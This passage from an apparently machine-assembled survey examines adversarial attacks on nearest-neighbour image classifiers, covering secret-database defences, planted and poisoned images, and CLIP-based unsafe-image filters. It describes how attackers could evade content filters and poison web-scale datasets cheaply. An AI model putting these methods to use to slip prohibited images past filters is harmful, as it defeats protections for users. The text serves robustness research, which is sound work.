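where a is the step size, y is the input's correct label, and each gradient is with respect to the pixels of the image in its brackets. Dubey and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so the 50 neighbours have a combined weight of 2.5, against 1 for the input. The attacker can't alter the stored images, so the attack applies to the input the pixel changes that would make the network misclassify images like it. Nothing in the formula measures whether the search would return different neighbours. The attacker also picks the neighbours once, at the start, so the second term is the same at every step.

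The nearest-neighbour feature-space attack (PGD-FS) targets the search directly. Each step is

x ← x + a · sign[∇ₓ Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(x)‖₂²],

where g gives the features that the defence searches. (Dubey and colleagues print the gradient with respect to the stored images' pixels, presumably a slip, since the attacker can change only x.) The attack moves the input away from its original neighbours until other images are closer. It uses no labels and none of the predictions that the defender has stored.

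PGD-FS also needs surprisingly little from the database. If ḡ is the mean of the neighbours' feature vectors, then

Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(x)‖² = K‖g(x) − ḡ‖² + Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − ḡ‖².

The last sum does not depend on x, so the attack moves the input away from one point, ḡ. An attacker with other photographs of similar things can estimate that point without any of the defender's images. But the attacker still needs g, or a good substitute for it, to compute the gradient.

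### What happened when the attacker had only some of the images

In the white-box test, the attacker had the ResNet-50 network, the feature extractor and the defender's full database of a billion photographs. Dubey and colleagues ran PGD, PGD-PR and PGD-FS for ten steps each at a range of perturbation sizes. They conclude that the defence provides only limited robustness against attackers who know about it. They plot the results of this test and the next two as curves but don't list the values.

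The other two tests used PGD-FS against a database of 500 million images. In one, the attacker had a random subset of the defender's images, and the defence became less accurate as the subset grew. A random tenth of the database, for example, would contain about five of the defender's 50 nearest neighbours, and the attacker's 50 nearest would be spread across roughly the defender's nearest 500. The test can't separate the effect of having more images from the effect of overlapping more with the defender's database, because both increase with the size of the subset.

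In the last test, both sides had 500 million images, and Dubey and colleagues varied how many the two databases shared. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was limited. This is the best evidence that secrecy helps, because the attacker knew the method and the features and had as many images as the defender. The result also suggests that knowing the defence alone is not enough for PGD-FS to succeed, although Wiyatno and colleagues describe the defence as ineffective if the attacker knows about either the defence or the database.

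The result is surprising, though, because PGD-FS uses the database only to estimate ḡ, and two equally large collections of similar photographs should give similar estimates. One possible explanation is that the input starts so close to ḡ that a small error can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose the defender's three nearest neighbours lie at 1, 2 and 3 along some direction in feature space, and the attacker's lie at 0.9, 2.2 and 3.1. The means are 2.00 and 2.07. An input at 2.5 moves right with either database, but an input at 2.05 moves right with the defender's images and left with the attacker's. Moving it far enough in either direction would still take it away from both sets of neighbours. The attack took only ten steps and may not have moved the input far enough, so some of the apparent protection could come from a weak attack.

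An attacker could avoid this problem by using the guide-image attack of Sabour and colleagues, which needs none of the stored photographs. Dubey and colleagues did not try this attack, so their overlap test shows that a secret database hinders PGD-FS, but not that it would stop a different attack by someone with access to the same features.

### Is a database a good secret?

Security researchers generally distrust defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Sitawarin and Wagner followed this principle when they gave their attacker all of DkNN's training images.

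The principle allows some secrets. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that a defender may hide a small amount of information if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. For example, *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a paper on detecting adversarial examples from a network's activations, treats the choice of which activation patterns to forbid as a key. A company could use different keys in different products, so that an attack developed on one would not work on another.

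A photograph database is large but fairly easy to replace, because computing a new image's features takes only one pass through the network. At 1,000 images a second, replacing 500 million images would take almost six days. Drawing a new random selection from a larger collection would be faster, but it would help less if the whole collection had leaked, because the attacker would already have every image the defender could select.

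How easily an attacker could extract the database depends on what the system shows its users. Each query reveals little if the system returns only a label, but reveals part of the database if the system also shows the neighbours to explain its decision. Papernot and McDaniel and Geirhos and colleagues all present such explanations as an advantage of neighbour search, but a defender who relies on a secret database would have to withhold them.

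A database also differs from a key in a more basic way, because two large collections of dog photographs have much in common, while an attacker can learn nothing about one random key from another. Geirhos and colleagues found that one stored image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes was enough to classify about 59% of test images correctly. They used DINOv2 features, which are much better for this purpose than Dubey and colleagues' features, but the result shows that even a very small collection can indicate roughly where each class lies in feature space.

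Attackers can also get large image collections. The public LAION-5B dataset lists the web addresses and captions of five billion images, ten times as many as in Dubey and colleagues' overlap test. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the images take up several hundred terabytes, but an attacker could delete each one after computing its features. If the attacker compressed the features as Dubey and colleagues did, all five billion images would need only about five terabytes. Captions could reduce the work much further, because someone attacking pictures of dogs could download only images with "dog" in the caption.

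No one has tested PGD-FS with such a public substitute against Dubey and colleagues' social-media photographs. If the overlap result holds for stronger attacks, a public collection of any size would be a poor substitute. If the result appeared only because the attack was weak, a few thousand well-chosen photographs might be enough.

Dubey and colleagues accept that hiding the database does not make the defence secure in a white-box setting. They argue that real attackers usually have partial knowledge, so such cases matter in practice. This is reasonable for a company that wants to make its content filter harder to attack. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes relying on secrecy as the main protection, which it calls risky at best, from using it as one measure among many.

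However, an accuracy figure that depends on secrecy does not measure how robust the classifier is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defines a model's obscurity as the difference between its true vulnerability and the vulnerability a particular attacker can find. Suppose a defence is 40% accurate against an attacker without the database and 10% accurate against one who has it, with the same perturbation budget. At least 30 points of the first figure are due to obscurity, because the damaging perturbations exist in both cases and the first attacker failed to find them.

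### Hiding the features instead

Dubey and colleagues gave the attacker the exact feature extractor in all their tests with PGD-FS, so they tested a secret database with known features. A defender could also keep the features secret, which might give more protection because both PGD-FS and a guide-image attack need the features' gradient.

The earlier black-box results give some indirect evidence for this, because the defence worked better against adversarial images made using a different network from the one that supplied its features. But those attacks targeted the classifier's label, so the difference doesn't show how well an attack on one network's features would transfer to another's.

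Secret features would also be harder to replace than secret images. After a leak, the defender would have to train or obtain another network and recompute the features of every stored photograph. Many of the best feature extractors are public, including the DINOv2 and CLIP models that Geirhos and colleagues use. A defender could hide which public model they chose, but an attacker could build an image that works against several likely candidates at once.

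### Planting images in the database

Secrecy offers less protection if the attacker can add images to the database. If the defender gathers images from social media, as Dubey and colleagues did, an attacker could post altered images with suitable hashtags and hope that the defender collects them. Experiments on related systems suggest this risk is realistic, although they did not test databases used to defend against adversarial examples.

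Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The owner of a website can change an image after the dataset's creators have listed its address, and anyone can buy the website's domain name once it expires. For $60, the researchers could have controlled about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset. They studied training data, but a defender who downloaded a search database from the same lists would face the same problem. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each image would let the defender detect replacements, and six of the ten datasets have adopted the researchers' recommended checks.

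A planted image also has to appear among the input's neighbours. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made images that a search returns for many unrelated queries. They took the average feature vector c of 100 sample queries and changed an ordinary image z to bring its features as close as possible to that average:

maximise cos(g(z + δ), c) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

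This reverses PGD-FS, which moves the input away from the average of its neighbours. The attacker needs to know the feature extractor and have some typical queries, but does not need to know which other images are in the database.

Image queries most closely match Dubey and colleagues' defence. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, a single planted image was the top result for 4% to 20% of image queries, depending on the model, and among the top ten for 67% to 91%. The small collection made this much easier than it would be among hundreds of millions of images, where far more photographs could fill the top 50 places. *Vis-Poison* (2026), which studies systems that retrieve images to help a model generate answers, reports that planted images became harder to retrieve as the database grew. With 30,000 images from the COCO dataset, one version of the attack still got its images retrieved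 57% to 80% of the time.

Dubey and colleagues' defence averages the network's predictions for 50 neighbours, so an attacker would probably need to plant several images that are retrieved as neighbours and that the network confidently misclassifies. This is difficult because the network will usually label an image "panda" if its late-layer features are like those of pandas. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove that finding the best image to plant is computationally hard (NP-hard), even for a single image and k = 1. They also found that approximate methods work in practice and that reducing the number of feature dimensions is an effective defence, so the compression that Dubey and colleagues apply to their features might also offer some protection.

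A defender could also look for images that appear in too many searches and lower their similarity scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on searches for images by text caption. Without the defence, a general-purpose planted image came first for 85% of queries, and with it the share fell to zero. But images aimed at a narrow group of similar queries still came first for 95% of those queries, down from 100%. Someone who wants one kind of prohibited photograph to pass as harmless would need only narrowly targeted images.

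Hiding the features had a mixed effect in the same text searches. Planted images built using substitute models ranked first in about 76% of searches on two of the target models, but in no more than 0.2% on two others. When the attacker had no substitute and could only query the target model, up to 100,000 times, the planted images ranked first in between 0.7% and 5% of searches.

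## Does the neighbour search add robustness beyond that of the features?

The robustness of a neighbour-based defence could come from the search or from the network that computes the features. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the network fixed and comparing its output with a vote among the input's neighbours in its feature space. If the search helps, an attacker should have to change the input more to alter the vote than to alter the output. This comparison is fair only if the two attacks are about equally good.

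### A stronger attack on the vote

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner improved their own attack from the year before, which had used a sigmoid to approximate the vote. The new version looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the prediction:

minimise Σᵢ max(wᵢ · (‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖₂² − η²) + Δ, 0) + c · ‖δ‖₂².

Here xᵢ is a guide sample, η is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and wᵢ is 1 for guides from the wrong class and −1 for guides from the correct class. Δ is a tiny margin that prevents ties, and c controls how heavily the attack penalises a larger change.

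A hinge function, max(·, 0), replaces the sigmoid. For a wrong-class guide, the hinge is positive until the guide is among the k nearest images and zero after that, so guides that already vote do not affect the attack's updates. Unlike the sigmoid's gradient, the hinge's does not shrink for guides far beyond the threshold.

The old attack only pulled the image towards a wrong class. The new one also pushes it away from guides in the correct class, which make up half of the total. With k = 5 and six guides, the sum reaches zero when the three wrong-class guides lie within the threshold and the three correct-class guides lie outside it, which gives the wrong class at least three of the five votes.

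The attack also recomputes the guides and the threshold at regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, because as the image changes it may approach correct-class examples that were not among the original guides.

The attack also runs once from the image itself and once from each of the nearest training images of other classes. The runs from training images start on the wrong side of the boundary and work back towards the original image, which helps when the attack would otherwise get stuck.

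Sitawarin and Wagner first tested the attack on a plain search of raw pixels, where they could compare it with a method by Yang and colleagues. For k = 1, that method finds the smallest possible change exactly. Each stored image is the nearest neighbour within some region of space, and the method computes the closest point in any region that belongs to the wrong class. For k = 5, every set of five stored images can have its own region. With 2,000 stored images, that is up to about 265 trillion regions, so the method checks only 50 nearby ones and its answer is approximate.

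The test used 2,000 MNIST images of threes and fives. The table shows the average ℓ2 change that each method found, with its running time.

| k | Yang and colleagues, exact | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (30 hours) | 2.48 (2 hours) | 3.43 (1 minute) | 2.75 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | – | 2.99 (11 hours) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 2.97 (5 minutes) |
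| 5 | – | 3.25 (44 hours) | 3.98 (1 minute) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

At k = 1, the 2019 attack overestimated the minimum change needed by 39%, and the 2020 attack by 11%. At k = 5, the 2020 attack finds smaller changes than the approximate method and takes five minutes instead of 44 hours. It may still overestimate the minimum at k = 5, because the true value is unknown.

### The same networks with and without the search

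Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked three defences on the full MNIST dataset. DkNN searched all four layers with k = 75. A simpler version searched only the last convolutional layer with k = 5. The third, based on Dubey and colleagues' defence, pooled features from three layers, reduced them to 64 numbers and averaged the predictions for 50 neighbours with equal weights.

They built each defence once on an ordinary network and once on an adversarially trained network of the same design. For comparison, they attacked the two networks directly with Carlini-Wagner. The table shows the average ℓ2 change needed for a successful attack, over 100 test images that each model had classified correctly.

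| Classifier | Features | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network output | ordinary | 98.8% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Network output | adversarially trained | 96.5% | – | – | 2.83 |
| Plain kNN | raw pixels | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |
| DkNN | ordinary | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| DkNN | adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| Single-layer kNN | ordinary | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
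| Single-layer kNN | adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | ordinary | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

None of the defences is more robust than the adversarially trained network on its own. With that network's features, the attacker needs a 13% to 19% smaller change to the input to fool the neighbour search than to fool the network's output. With ordinary features, DkNN raises the change needed by 26% compared with the network's output and the single-layer search raises it by 9%, while Dubey and colleagues' method lowers it by 10%. Adversarial training has a much larger effect, doubling the change needed to fool the network and raising it by 40% to 90% for the three defences.

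The 2019 attack would have suggested that the neighbour search adds a little robustness. It needed an average change of 2.93 to fool the single-layer search on adversarially trained features, compared with 2.83 for the network alone, and it failed on 3% of the images. The new attack succeeded on every image with an average change of 2.30.

All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack might find smaller changes. The ranking would reverse only if Carlini-Wagner overestimated the change needed for the adversarially trained network by at least 15% while the neighbour attack was nearly exact. This seems unlikely, because the neighbour attack overestimated by 11% in the only case with a known answer.

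An attacker must change an image more to fool plain kNN on raw pixels than to fool any of the searches on ordinary features. The pixel search and the single-layer search both use k = 5, so they are easy to compare. Moving from pixels to ordinary features raises clean accuracy from 96.7% to 99.1% but cuts the change needed from 2.19 to 1.52. Adversarially trained features raise it to 2.30 and keep most of the gain in accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found, on three small datasets of simple greyscale images, that other methods that compare raw pixels with training examples can also be more robust than ordinary networks.

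One clear benefit of the search in this table is that it raises the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 96.5% to as much as 98.7%. Some users might accept a 19% smaller safety margin in return. But training against weaker attacks can also raise clean accuracy while reducing robustness, and the table includes only one adversarially trained network, so it cannot show which method gives the better trade-off.

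The test is also weak evidence about Dubey and colleagues' full system, because its database was the MNIST training set rather than a billion web photographs and it used the simplest of their three weighting schemes. A denser database might make the neighbours harder to change by surrounding the input with more images of its own class, but it would also contain wrong-class images closer to the input. Sitawarin and Wagner say they cannot conclude that the method would fail on ImageNet.

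DkNN also has a credibility score, which the network alone lacks. The new attack normally produces images with very low credibility, because it stops at the smallest change that fools DkNN. When Sitawarin and Wagner made it continue until about 98% of the neighbours came from the wrong class, credibility reached at least 0.275 and the average change grew to 3.39. It grew to 4.03 when all the neighbours came from the wrong class. Changes of this size are easy to see and often contain parts of a digit from the wrong class.

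A change of 3.39 is larger than the 2.83 needed to fool the adversarially trained network, so the neighbour search may add some protection if the defender can reject images. However, a threshold of 0.275 could reject more than a quarter of ordinary images. The result also covers only ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, and Sitawarin and Wagner note that a better attack might overturn it.

### Evidence from colour photographs

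The strongest result in favour of neighbour search comes from Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 defence on CIFAR-10. On an adversarially trained ResNet-20, the attacker needed an average change of 2.30 to fool the search and 1.24 to fool the network. The table shows accuracy when the attacker's changes are limited to a given ℓ2 size.

| Largest ℓ2 change | Network output | Neighbour search |
|---|---|---|
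| 0 | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 74.5% |
| 1.0 | 49.2% | 63.7% |
| 1.5 | 27.1% | 51.5% |

The search's lead grows from 6 points to more than 24 as the permitted change increases. That could mean the neighbours are harder to change, or that the attack on the search often got stuck and found larger changes than necessary. This simple attack pulled the image towards a group of wrong-class examples. With ordinary features, the search made the network less robust, and the average change that fooled it fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

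The 2020 paper did not repeat the CIFAR-10 test. On MNIST, its attack found changes 8% to 37% smaller than the 2019 version did. The attack would have to find changes 46% smaller on CIFAR-10 to eliminate the neighbour search's lead, so the MNIST results alone do not refute the earlier finding.

Wang and colleagues' experiments give more reason to doubt that the neighbour search adds robustness beyond that of the features. They used an adversarially trained VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When they attacked a search of the fourth block with Sitawarin and Wagner's original method, the neighbours were 50.8% accurate. The network's own output was 31.7% accurate under PGD, so the search seemed to add 19 points. Under the stronger ASK-Attack, the neighbours' accuracy fell to 36.7%, which reduced the gain to 5 points. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the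 neighbours were 34.5% accurate, a gain of less than 3 points.

The remaining gap is difficult to interpret because the two figures come from different attacks. PGD directly raises the network's own loss, while ASK-Attack raises a smooth substitute for the neighbour vote, using reference images that it selects once at the start. If ASK-Attack fails on some images where a better attack would succeed, the vote will look more robust than it is. Running ASK-Attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowers the 36.7% only to 36.0%, but more steps cannot correct a poor choice of reference images or a poor substitute for the vote.

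The figures also come from different layers. Wang and colleagues report that the fifth block is about as robust as the network's output, and that the third and fourth are more robust. A classifier with no neighbour search might therefore also be more robust if it used the fourth block. Testing this would require training an ordinary final layer on the fourth block and attacking the resulting classifier with PGD.

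The gap also depends on how the network was trained. The table compares neighbours at the fourth block under ASK-Attack with the network's output under PGD, both at 8/255. The Imagenette results use a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Training | Neighbours | Network output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 36.7% | 31.7% | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | 41.7% | 30.9% | 10.8 |
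| CIFAR-10 | ASK-Defense | 43.6% | 40.4% | 3.2 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial training | 26.7% | 19.6% | 7.1 |
| Imagenette | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.2 |
| Imagenette | ASK-Defense | 30.6% | 29.9% | 0.7 |

The neighbours lead in every row, but on both datasets their lead is smallest with ASK-Defense, which produced the most robust network, and on Imagenette it almost disappears. This is probably because ASK-Defense makes the final layers nearly as robust as the fourth block, so there is less to gain by searching an earlier layer. If the search added a fixed amount of robustness, better training should not reduce its lead this much.

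### How robust the best classifiers are

Even if the search adds a few points, better training adds much more. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy that a stronger attack later produces. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
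| Best ResNet-18-type network | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| Best ResNet-18 trained without extra images | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% |

The leading network uses no neighbour search. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this very large network on an extra 300 million synthetic images. It was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

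Wang and colleagues compared training methods under ASK-Attack. Their highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget was 45.9%, for a neighbour search over two blocks of a network trained with ASK-Defense. That is close to the result for Mądry and colleagues' network, nearly 7 points below the best ResNet-18 trained without extra images, and almost 28 below the leader. Differences in architecture, training and attack account for some of these gaps. A neighbour search might still improve a network as robust as the current leader, but no one has tested that combination with a strong attack on the neighbours.

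That kind of test can overstate robustness, as the leaderboard's second entry shows. MeanSparse adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to raise accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack that used a substitute gradient for the new operation reduced it to 73.1%, slightly below the original network. A neighbour search is also added to a trained network, and its vote is even harder to differentiate.

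Methods that reuse a network's features without retraining it can fail in the same way. Yagoda and colleagues trained a classifier on the frozen features of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and one version appeared to be 46.0% accurate under AutoAttack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that its accuracy fell to 17.3% under a simple attack that averages over the model's random noise.

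Two other RobustBench entries rely on how classes are arranged in feature space. ClusTR, which trains a network to cluster its features by class, has 0.0% accuracy under attack, and a method that restricts where each class may lie in the hidden layers has 0.3%. Mao and colleagues' method, which combines a triplet loss with training on attacked images, has 47.4%. These results fit Su and colleagues' finding that tight clusters alone do not resist attack.

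### Neighbour search on large pretrained models

Recent neighbour classifiers often use features from large pretrained models such as CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests how much the features matter by changing the model while keeping the search the same.

The task is to recognise sexually explicit images. The database contains 1,500 images: 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 in an intermediate class. The classifier gives each input the label of its single nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

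The attacker knows the model but has none of the stored images. Instead, the attack takes 16 other images from the target class and brings the input's features closer to theirs:

minimise Σᵢ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(yᵢ)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where φ gives features scaled to length one and yᵢ is one of the 16 images. This is a guide-image attack, the kind that Dubey and colleagues did not try against their secret database.

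To make the models more robust, the researchers fine-tuned them without labels on ImageNet images attacked with a budget of 4/255. The training kept the features of each attacked image close to those the original model gave the clean image. The table shows how often the search assigned the correct class. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Features | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
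|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
| DINO, adversarially fine-tuned | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

With ordinary CLIP features, the attack hides almost every unsafe image, even though the attacker has never seen the database. Adversarial fine-tuning raises accuracy on attacked unsafe images by about 71 points without lowering it on clean ones. Both rows use the same rule and stored images, so the improvement comes entirely from the features.

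The 75.0% probably overstates accuracy against an attacker who has the database. That attacker could aim for the safe images nearest to the input instead of the average of 16 others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing the nearest reference images instead of random ones lowered accuracy at the third block by 11 points.

A second experiment did give the attacker the stored images. The model chose which of two images was more similar to a third, and its choices were compared with those people had made for the same images. This is in effect a nearest-neighbour search with a database of two. The attacker could change the third image by up to 4/255 and use the gradient of both comparisons. Ordinary CLIP's agreement with people fell from 87.2% to zero, while the fine-tuned version's fell from 90.6% to 74.3%. Increasing the attack from 50 steps to 1,000 did not lower the 74.3%, and neither did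 adding Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The paper also compares the search with a classifier that the creators of the LAION image dataset use to filter unsafe images. The classifier uses features from an ordinary CLIP model and was trained on 240,000 examples. The table leaves out the intermediate class, and the attacks target only the CLIP features.

| Detector | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
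|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's trained classifier | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Neighbour search, ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Neighbour search, fine-tuned CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |

With ordinary features, the trained classifier is more robust than the search, but the comparison favours the classifier. The attack moves the features towards those of another class, which changes the neighbours directly but affects the classifier only indirectly. When the attacker also had access to the trained classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The two systems also use different CLIP models. A direct test of the search would require attacking both a trained classifier and a neighbour search on the fine-tuned CLIP features, with full knowledge of each.
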